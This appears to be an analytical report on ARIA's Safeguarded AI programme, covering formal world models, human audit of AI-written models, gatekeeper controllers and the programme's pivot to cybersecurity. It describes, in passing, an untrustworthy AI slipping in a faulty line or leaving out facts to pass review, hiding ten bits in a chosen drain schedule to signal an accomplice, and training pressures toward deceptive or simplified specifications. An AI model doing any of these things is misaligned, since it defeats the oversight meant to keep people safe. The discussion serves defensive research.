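| Testable by query | Starting at level 5 gives an overflow risk of 3% | Still possible, with longer computing times |
| Open to dispute by an expert | An engineer can replace 1/3 with 0.4 and see what changes | Possible within one expert's subject, harder where subjects meet |

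A model can have one of these properties without another. An engineer can query an opaque neural network without being able to read any of it. People can read PoE-World's programs one rule at a time, but the programs are hard to understand as a whole. A table of constants might include a source for every entry and still give an expert nothing to dispute, because it doesn't show what the constants do.

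The ability to read the whole model is the one property certain to be lost as the model grows, and it seems to be what people picture when they hear that humans will audit the model. It also matters most for finding omissions. Someone who reads the whole tank model can notice that it never mentions rain, but a person who reads only 1,000 lines of a 100,000-line model can't, because rain might be in the other 99,000.

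Reviewers of a large model can still trace numbers to their sources, but only for a sample. Suppose the model contains 5,000 measured numbers, each linked to its source. A reviewer checks 300 at random and finds that every source supports its number. She can then be 95% confident that at most 1% of the 5,000 numbers, or about 50, lack support from their sources. The sample helps little if one of those is the capacity of the main drain.

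Queries remain the most useful way for people to check a model. They also preserve a formal model's advantage over an opaque simulator, because a prover can answer a question about every possible case instead of a sample of them. For example, "Is there any weather in which the level rises for seven minutes in a row?" has a definite answer. But someone has to think of the question, and if the model doesn't include weather, someone has to add it before the question has any meaning.

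Whether an expert can dispute a large model depends on how its builders divided it. If rainfall and pumps are separate parts, a hydrologist can check the rainfall and an engineer can check the pumps. But neither is trained to judge what happens when heavy rain cuts the power to the pumps, so both could miss a mistake there.

Auditors can sometimes avoid reading the large model. The engineers could use a detailed simulation of weather, pipes and pumps to come up with a short claim, such as that the chance of a rise never exceeds 1/3 while the lid is on. If that claim is true of the real tank, the certificate holds, whatever mistakes the simulation contains. The auditors then need to examine only the claim and the evidence for it, which includes the simulation. Lahiri describes something similar in software, where a single well-chosen condition that a whole module must always satisfy can replace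 hundreds of conditions on its separate functions and make review manageable. This is probably the most promising way to limit how much people must read, wherever a suitable short claim exists.

### When an AI writes the model

An AI that writes a large model will make systematic mistakes. When Claude Sonnet wrote a model of ZooKeeper, it followed published models where the real software behaves differently. An AI with a habit like this will repeat it in every model it writes, and a reviewer who learned from the same textbooks may well miss it.

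Spot checks work fairly well against frequent mistakes. If a model has 50 faulty lines in random places and a reviewer carefully reads a random 5% of it, she has a 92% chance of finding at least one and can then send the whole model back. But if an untrustworthy AI has inserted a single faulty line that makes a dangerous plan look safe, she has only a 5% chance of finding it this way. The AI could also mislead her with a model in which every line is true, by leaving out the rain or citing only the readings from dry months.

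This can go wrong without any bad intent. If developers train an AI on whether it delivers a finished proof, training will favour models and specifications that are easy to prove things about, such as a model of a tank that leaves out rain. Engineers can reduce this pressure by using one system to write the model and another to search for the proof, and by freezing the model before the search begins. They should also treat any later request to "simplify" the model as a change to the safety claim, which must be argued for again from the evidence.

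### Counterexamples and other aids

People can get help with the audit in several ways, and computation does more for some of them than for others.

A computer can generate histories that the model allows and show them to somebody who knows the real system. For the tank, the shortest route to an overflow is seven rises in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 2,187 under the model. An engineer may remember that this happened twice last autumn, when it rained, and realize without reading the model that it leaves out rain. The computer can also search for the smallest change that breaks the guarantee. The tank's overflow risk reaches 1% when the chance of a rise is about 0.346, little more than one percentage point above the model's value. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares Guaranteed Safe AI with the way structural engineers model physical forces and estimate tolerances,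 and this kind of search gives the tank's engineers a tolerance to consider.

With more computation, a search finds more counterexamples, and in larger models. People must still recognise which ones are strange, so it helps to show them a few well-chosen cases instead of thousands.

TiCoder, a system by Lahiri and colleagues, chooses cases that expose ambiguity in the user's request. A language model writes several candidate programs, and TiCoder finds inputs on which they disagree and asks the user which result is right. For a request to find the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every candidate that keeps duplicates. In a small controlled study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it, and they found the work less mentally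 demanding with it.

This is encouraging, but the developers were judging short benchmark programs, not models of physical systems, and they still got about one in six wrong. According to Lahiri, the design of richer ways for people and AI to work on specifications is largely unexplored. The evidence for human audit is therefore much weaker than the evidence for machine-written proofs.

The same idea applies to whole models, as it did to the simulators Schwoebel and colleagues compared. If several AI systems each write a formal model of the tank, a solver can search for situations in which the models differ. Extra models require only computation. If each model independently had a 10% chance of leaving out rain, three models would all leave it out only one time in a thousand. But the omissions aren't independent if the AI systems all start from the same description. If one description in twenty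 leads every AI that reads it to leave out rain, the risk can't fall below 5%, no matter how many models the engineers commission. Using different AI systems helps somewhat, and giving them different sources of evidence probably helps more. People have to arrange for these differences and settle the disagreements between the models.

Translating a model back into plain language helps people who can't read the formal version. An AI that has not seen the original request describes the specification, and the engineer compares the description with what she wanted. She would see the mistake at once if she read "In any given minute, the chance of an overflow is at most 1%". However, the translator may describe what the author obviously meant instead of what was written. Given the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, a language model might recognise the theorem and write "positive whole numbers",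 which hides the error. Removing comments and helpful names from the formal text makes this less likely. A second AI can also turn the plain version back into formal language, so that a prover can test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. Only the engineer can judge whether the plain version describes what she wants.

### Watching the real system

Engineers can also check the model against observations while the system runs. For the tank, a monitor could start with a score of 1, multiply it by 3/2 after each rise and by 3/4 after each fall. If the chance of a rise is at most 1/3, the average score can't go up, since

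(1/3) × (3/2) + (2/3) × (3/4) = 1.

The probability that the score ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, by the same reasoning as for the tank's certificate. If it does reach 100, the engineers have good reason to think the model is wrong and can shut off the inflow.

This monitor is too slow to save the tank. On a rainy day, when the level has a 1/2 chance of rising each minute, the score takes roughly 80 minutes to reach 100, but the tank is full or empty after 21 minutes on average. Seven rises in a row would make the tank overflow with the score at only 17. A company with hundreds of similar tanks could still use the monitor, by pooling the readings and correcting the model before most of the tanks were in danger.

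A faster computer doesn't help much, because the monitor is waiting for data. It could use the extra computation to watch for a thousand faults at once, by scoring each separately and averaging the scores. But a single fault's score would then have to grow a thousand times larger to raise the alarm, which would take nearly two more hours of rain. A rain gauge would work immediately, but somebody has to realise that the tank needs one, which is the same knowledge the model was missing.

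### Whether human reading is the bottleneck

An obvious objection is that the proposal moves the bitter lesson's problem instead of solving it, because search for models and proofs improves with computation but people's reading speed doesn't. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* itself says that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. If AI systems produce models at a similar rate, people will either delay the work or start approving models they haven't read carefully. Careless approval is worse than delay, and probably more likely in a company with competitors.

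In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and other experts in formal mathematics welcome AI's new ability to prove theorems but are deeply concerned by calls to formalize everything as fast as possible. They think a large, well-coordinated effort could greatly expand mathematics, but a poor one would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage. A careless definition of "overflow" in a shared library of water systems could do similar harm, since every later proof would inherit it.

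People don't have to reread everything each time. Mathlib is useful partly because experts have checked its definitions, so people reviewing a theorem that uses only those definitions need to read only a short statement. A trusted library of models of pumps, valves and tanks could do the same for engineers. When a model changes, they can read the changes and use software to find the proofs that depend on them. Human work would then grow with the number of new assumptions, which may be much smaller than the number of lines. People would still have to review the assumptions about a new kind of system, because no library would contain them.

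AI can also help with the audit, but whether people can check its work depends on what it reports. If it claims to have found a problem, people can usually check the claim easily. It can show the empty list that satisfies the specification, or point to the page in the maintenance log that contradicts a number. An assistant nobody trusts can therefore still be useful, just as an untrusted prover can. If it reports no problems, there is nothing to check, because no certificate shows that a model includes everything that matters about the world. The model may be good, or the assistant may have missed the same problem as the author, or it may be hiding something.

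Setting AI assistants against one another helps with this. If one writes the model and others are rewarded for each real fault they find in it, more computation makes the search for faults more thorough. Finding no faults is also better evidence for the model when many capable critics have looked than when only one has. It still isn't proof, because the critics can all miss the same fault, just as several models written from one description can all leave out the rain.

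Engineers can measure how good an audit is by planting errors in the model. Suppose they plant 20, and the reviewers find 15 of them along with 30 real errors. If the planted errors were as hard to find as the real ones, the reviewers caught about three quarters of the real errors too, so about ten remain. The engineers can then repeat the test with AI assistance and see whether reviewers catch a larger share. They can also test for omissions by deleting something the model included, such as rain, and checking whether the reviewers notice. A computer can generate as many of these tests as the engineers want, but it can delete only what a person or machine has already thought to include.

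## What the Safeguarded AI programme planned, changed and delivered

ARIA's £59 million programme set out to combine all these parts and apply them to a real problem. It began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. So far, ARIA has cancelled the machine-learning part of the plan, moved the applications from physical systems to cybersecurity, and appointed a new director.

### The gatekeeper

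In the first thesis, Dalrymple planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out what another AI's actions would do in the world and keeps them within agreed limits. Developers usually test an AI by asking it a long list of questions or having experts try to make it misbehave, which covers only the cases that somebody tries. Dalrymple wanted a limit on the risk that holds for an infinite family of starting conditions. For the tank, the family might combine every starting level up to 3 with every chance up to 1/3 that the level rises.

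A gatekeeper would come from several copies of a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models, with each copy trained further for its own job:

1. One copy helps the tank's engineers write the model and the specification, which the engineers then audit.
2. Another searches for a proof that a controller meets the specification, and a checker accepts or rejects the certificate.
3. Another becomes the controller. Training adapts it, and may shrink it, until a verifier can handle it. When a proof fails, the cases that broke it can become new training examples.

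The finished controller would also have a more cautious backup. For instance, the main controller might keep the tank fairly full to give the village a good reserve. Whenever the verifier couldn't confirm that the main controller's next move was safe, the backup would take over and perhaps just open the drain. The backup would do the job less well, but its guarantee would cover more situations.

### What would count as success

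Dalrymple meant each part of the programme to answer a sceptical claim. The tools team would build software that let experts who aren't mathematicians model their own systems, in answer to the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. The machine-learning team would answer the claim that provably safe AI could never compete by building a controller for an important system, with proved limits on its risk. At least in simulation, the controller had to perform better than uncertified ones and cope better when things went wrong. Finally, an organisation would have to keep such a controller running in production to show that people would use one.

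He wanted the programme to end with a convincing demonstration in at least one field where full use would be worth billions of pounds, such as balancing a power grid, managing supply chains or running clinical trials. He thought success in any one of the three parts would make the programme valuable.

He set strict rules for choosing a field. The problem had to come in many sizes, from almost trivial to larger than anyone can handle today. Scientists had to understand the basics already and be able to measure what mattered, and small differences in starting conditions couldn't make the prediction useless. Ideally, the only difficulty would be the number of parts to model. The rules might allow a model of a national water network but would exclude one of its customers' mood. They made success more likely, but success would show only that machines can assemble known science into large models,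 which falls well short of the discovery Sutton has in mind.

The programme also had a political goal. Dalrymple estimated that people expected AI with quantitative guarantees to take 30 years to develop and meanwhile to earn about 3% of what unconstrained AI could. In his game-theoretic model, if they came to expect it to take under 15 years and earn more than 5%, governments and companies could rationally agree to use powerful AI only with such guarantees.

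### ARIA cancels the machine-learning work

In a 2025 call for proposals, ARIA offered £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget, to a single non-profit organisation. The organisation's researchers would adapt frontier models to write world models, reason consistently about them, prove limits on risk and train controllers. Dalrymple wanted this work done in secret, because a method for making AI obey any specification would also let people make it obey harmful ones. ARIA had already funded a few teams to prepare full proposals, and applications closed on 1 October 2025.

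By the end of November, ARIA had cancelled the competition. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, supported this. He now expected many of the abilities he had planned to fund to "come online soon by default". When he told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, which Dalrymple says he hadn't realised they could do.

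The money stayed in the programme and went to the tools.

### Overtaken, or proved right?

This looks like an example of the bitter lesson in the programme's own research. A specialist team would have spent £18 million adapting AI to a few jobs, while companies with far more computation trained general models that might soon do those jobs anyway. Sutton describes researchers being overtaken in slightly more time than a project takes, but Dalrymple expected it to happen before this project had properly started.

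His forecast has held up well for proofs and software. Within a year, Claude had written 180 million lines of proofs about open-source libraries, and Specula's agents had modelled 48 real software systems. There is much less evidence for physical systems. The neural certificates that Žikelić, Yang and their colleagues verified covered systems with two to six variables, whereas a power grid has thousands. ARIA may have been right to leave proof search to the AI companies, but it may also have lost something by giving up on verifiable controllers, which those companies have less reason to develop.

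It isn't a clean example of the bitter lesson, though. ARIA acted on a forecast, and nobody built the specialised systems, so nobody could compare them with general ones. The plan was also to make them by training general models further for a narrow purpose, not by writing rules by hand, and Sutton would probably not object to that kind of learning.

One can also see the cancellation as favourable to the programme. Dalrymple had always intended to rely on other people's frontier models, and he wanted a language and a checker that any AI could use, so faster progress elsewhere would make the tools more valuable. He hoped that AI companies would train their next models on the toolkit's problems, such as verifying a firewall. An AI would find it harder to cheat a trusted checker than an ordinary set of tests, because the checker accepts only a proof that covers every case.

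This defence is weakened because the AI that arrived used other tools. Claude's proofs about software libraries used Rocq, and its proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis are in Lean. Those successes support building checkers for whatever AI comes along. But people had built Rocq and Lean years earlier for other reasons, so the successes are little evidence of whether anyone needs ARIA's new language. The case for the language rests mainly on physical systems, where a model has to combine water levels, deliveries and unknown probabilities, and the language is still untested there.

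ARIA also moved the £18 million into the part of the programme that depends most on human design. If general models can replace a specialist machine-learning team, they might soon design modelling languages too.

The cancelled work included the AI "copilots" that would have written models with domain experts, which was the programme's most direct answer to Sutton. Under the new plan, general AI models and better interfaces are supposed to take the copilots' place. Dei Vilkinsons, who runs HASH, a software company in the programme, wrote in HASH's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that the new thesis had "stepped back" from machine learning for world models, and that his company would keep investing in that work.

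### From power grids to firewalls

ARIA next scaled back the work on applications. In 2024, it had set aside £5.4 million for ten teams to study possible uses in safety-critical fields, and planned to spend another £8.4 million on a second phase about a year later (ARIA, 2024). In early 2026, it dropped the second phase but let the existing projects finish.

ARIA's programme page says the gatekeeper was meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of offering powerful AI than a general chat service. That only helps if people can't easily get the same capabilities without the gatekeeper. ARIA had thought that developers might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available, but concluded that this was wrong. Cybersecurity seemed more urgent and quicker to show results. Dalrymple pointed out that power grids and water systems now send commands over the internet that once went through dedicated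 wires, and that more and more people can use AI to attack these systems.

Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. She had helped run the programme since before it began. In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American project, as evidence that verified software can withstand real attackers. Its verified components held up when professional hackers attacked real machines, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. Such proofs used to take so much work that few people could afford them, and she expects AI to change this.

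Her measure of success is looser than Dalrymple's. She asks for "credible proof points" by the end of 2027, meaning verified systems that real users can compare with what they have now, and a toolkit that made them possible. She expects other people to build the most important applications after the programme ends. She may well be right, but that will make the programme hard to judge in 2027.

The move to cybersecurity makes the programme more likely to succeed, but we would learn less from that success about formal models of the physical world. This is because a program's code already contains the rules it follows, while somebody has to discover the rules that govern a physical system such as a tank. ARIA narrowed the problem further in its first cybersecurity call by excluding attacks that trick people, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers or use physical signals such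 as a chip's power consumption. That is sensible, since stopping purely digital attacks would leave defenders more time for the rest. Still, proving that a firewall stops strangers from sending commands to the tank's drain would not show whether the operator's own commands will make the tank overflow.

Ammann still wants to move towards physical systems as the tools improve, and is considering another call for applications in 2027.

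### What exists so far

| Part | What exists | What is still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Papers on connecting systems, stability and unknown probabilities | A single definition of the modelling language, due in September 2026 |
| Proof platform | Early code for a proof database called Kolm | Tools that people can use, by the end of 2027 |
| Modelling software | Petrinaut, an open-source library for building and simulating Petri nets | An interface to the whole toolkit |
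| Physical applications | A report on drug supply chains, with a library of processes and mathematical models | A certified controller in use |
| Cybersecurity | Calls for proposals | The names of the first winners, and their verified software |

The theory is furthest along. Myers, Capucci and Staton, whose work on the modelling language was discussed earlier, all lead projects that ARIA funds. In August 2026, ARIA listed 22 theory projects, 15 active and 7 closed. But the effort to combine them had already become much narrower. The mathematician John Baez, an outside observer who knows many of the people involved, reported in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) that Dalrymple had cut most teams off from the main project and left them free to work on what they liked. The few that remained would concentrate on software for programming with category theory, Libkind and Myers's framework,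 and some example applications.

Baez also reported that Myers, Libkind, Capucci and others were to write a 300-page "thesis" on how it all works by September 2026. This appears to be the dissertation-length definition that Dalrymple asked for in 2024. In late September, ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed it as an "intended output", and it is unclear whether it has come out since. The framework's foundations were still changing in the summer. *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* (2026), which Myers co-wrote, corrects examples in one of his earlier papers in which some of the framework's arrows pointed the wrong way.

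ARIA (2025) offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams for the platform and its interfaces. Kolm, a proof database, is at the centre of the platform. In Ammann's design, each AI agent works on its own copy of the models and proofs. For example, one agent might prove that the upper tank never releases more than four litres a minute. The database checks the proof before storing the result, then sends it to the other copies, where another agent can use it to prove something about the lower tank. If somebody later changes the upper tank, only the proofs that depend on it need checking again. Dalrymple says the aim is to let a very large number of AI agents work on one enormous proof.

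Dalrymple also wants Kolm to accept theorems that Lean has checked. This would give Kolm a great deal of mathematics at once, but Kolm would then depend on two checkers, and a bug in either one, such as July's bug in Lean's kernel, could let in a false theorem.

### Drug supply chains

HASH led the application project closest to the original plan. *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* reports that HASH's SAILS team conducted more than 100 interviews during 2025 with over 80 people who manage drug supply chains at more than 40 companies. The team built a library of supply-chain processes, worked with the University of Oxford and others to turn the processes into mathematical models, and made synthetic data to test the models on.

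In a post for Ink & Switch, Vilkinsons gives an example of what a controller might do. A vaccine shipment is late and its container is warming up. The controller can let it continue, put it in cold storage, change the route or send replacement stock. It tries to reduce waste, delay and cost, but the specification forbids it from delivering a batch that has failed its quality checks or taking stock from a more urgent destination. Petrinaut can model this with a token that moves between lorry, warehouse and quarantine while its temperature and remaining shelf life change continuously.

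The interviews suggest that writing such models may be harder than the 2024 plan implied. HASH found that companies keep much of their real decision-making in spreadsheets, meetings and people's heads. In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), Vilkinsons says that a process that appears to have ten steps may have 50, with 20 branches, and that no one can build a realistic simulation without the experts who know the process. Searching company records will not find rules that nobody wrote down. An AI could interview far more people than HASH did, so computation might still help a lot, but the content would come from human knowledge.

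The synthetic data have a related weakness. If the experts forget to mention that drivers sometimes leave the refrigerated doors open, the data won't include it either, and a controller could pass every test and still spoil the vaccine.

HASH says that Petrinaut now supports supply-chain modelling and optimisation on HASH's commercial platform. This is real use of the programme's software, but HASH doesn't report a certified controller there. In June 2026, Vilkinsons still described real-world applications as the goal for the following year. Apparently nobody, in this programme or elsewhere, has yet relied on an AI-built, audited model of a physical system to put a certified controller into service.

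The cybersecurity work is at an earlier stage. Its first call closed on 1 July 2026, and on 3 December ARIA said it would name the winners "in the coming months". By then it had also opened a rolling call for teams to build verified software in eight-week cycles and hand it to a central group of testers to attack.

### What Dalrymple still believes

ARIA said only that Dalrymple had decided to move to a new role after establishing the programme's technical foundations. He discussed his change of direction in *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He still thinks the engineering can work, but he no longer believes the world will agree to use it, and he has lost much of his fear of what AI will do if it isn't used.

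He compares unsafe AI to uranium, which people can use in a properly built container. The AI would work in isolation, and every product it output, such as a program or a small neural network that does one job, would come with proofs.

An AI could hide a message even in an answer that has been proved safe. Suppose 1,024 schedules for opening the drain would all keep the tank's overflow risk under 1%. By choosing one of them, the AI could send ten bits of information to an accomplice outside. Dalrymple would add tiebreakers, perhaps 50, such as the least wasted water and then the fewest valve movements, until the AI could prove that only one schedule was left. He guesses that tasks worth 5% to 12% of GDP could have specifications like this. That may be optimistic, because proving that no other schedule is as good is usually much harder than proving that one schedule is safe.

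He also remains confident about world models. He argues that the best scientific theories are short, while good engineering designs are hugely complicated. AI could therefore produce designs and proofs that nobody understands, as long as they rest on scientific assumptions that people can audit. He imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists doing this with AI's help. The argument is fairly strong for the flow of water or the stability of a power grid, but weaker for the supply chains HASH studied, which depend heavily on exceptions and habits.

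When he drew up the first version of the plan in 2022, he expected it to take five to ten years. He thinks the research is on schedule and will produce useful tools by the end of 2027, but that this is too late for them to be the main defence against a dangerous superintelligence. He said the tools for modelling physical systems were still "all theory", although people were starting to write the software.

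From 2022 to 2025 he assumed that every country and company with enough computing power to be dangerous would agree to use AI through a gatekeeper or something equally safe. He now considers this politically impossible because of a reported Chinese project to end the country's dependence on chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML. He argues that even if the project fails, China's leaders have reason to expect it to succeed, and therefore have little reason to accept a slowdown. He still thinks the United States and China could agree to keep the most capable models away from the general public. Ammann also considers a timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before, and has made society's resilience to AI the programme's main aim instead.

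Dalrymple's views on alignment, meaning whether AI systems will have good values, are much further from the programme's. He used to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 70%, and now puts it below 5%. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a dialogue with Vals from his last months as director, Dalrymple (who goes by davidad) argues that language models learn a good deal about goodness from human writing. He expects further reflection and training to improve their values, and he no longer wants recognisably human institutions to keep control of the far future. He still expects rogue AI to appear, but thinks well-meaning AI systems will outnumber it and can use formal proofs to establish trust among themselves.

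His main evidence comes from long philosophical conversations with successive AI models, several of which began to strike him as wise in 2025. He admits he can't pass this evidence on to anyone else. A model that had only learned to sound wise might give the same answers, so the conversations are a poor reason to check AI's work less carefully.

His new views also conflict with one of his 2025 hopes for the toolkit, that AI companies would train their models on problems a proof checker could mark. He now urges them to stop using automatic checks as rewards, because he thinks this teaches models to deceive. He would rather have an AI judge its own attempts carefully.

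The programme doesn't depend on his being right about any of this. Ammann plans to get useful work from AI systems without trusting them blindly. But she says that how much they can contribute will depend on how reliable and well aligned they are, and she lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030.
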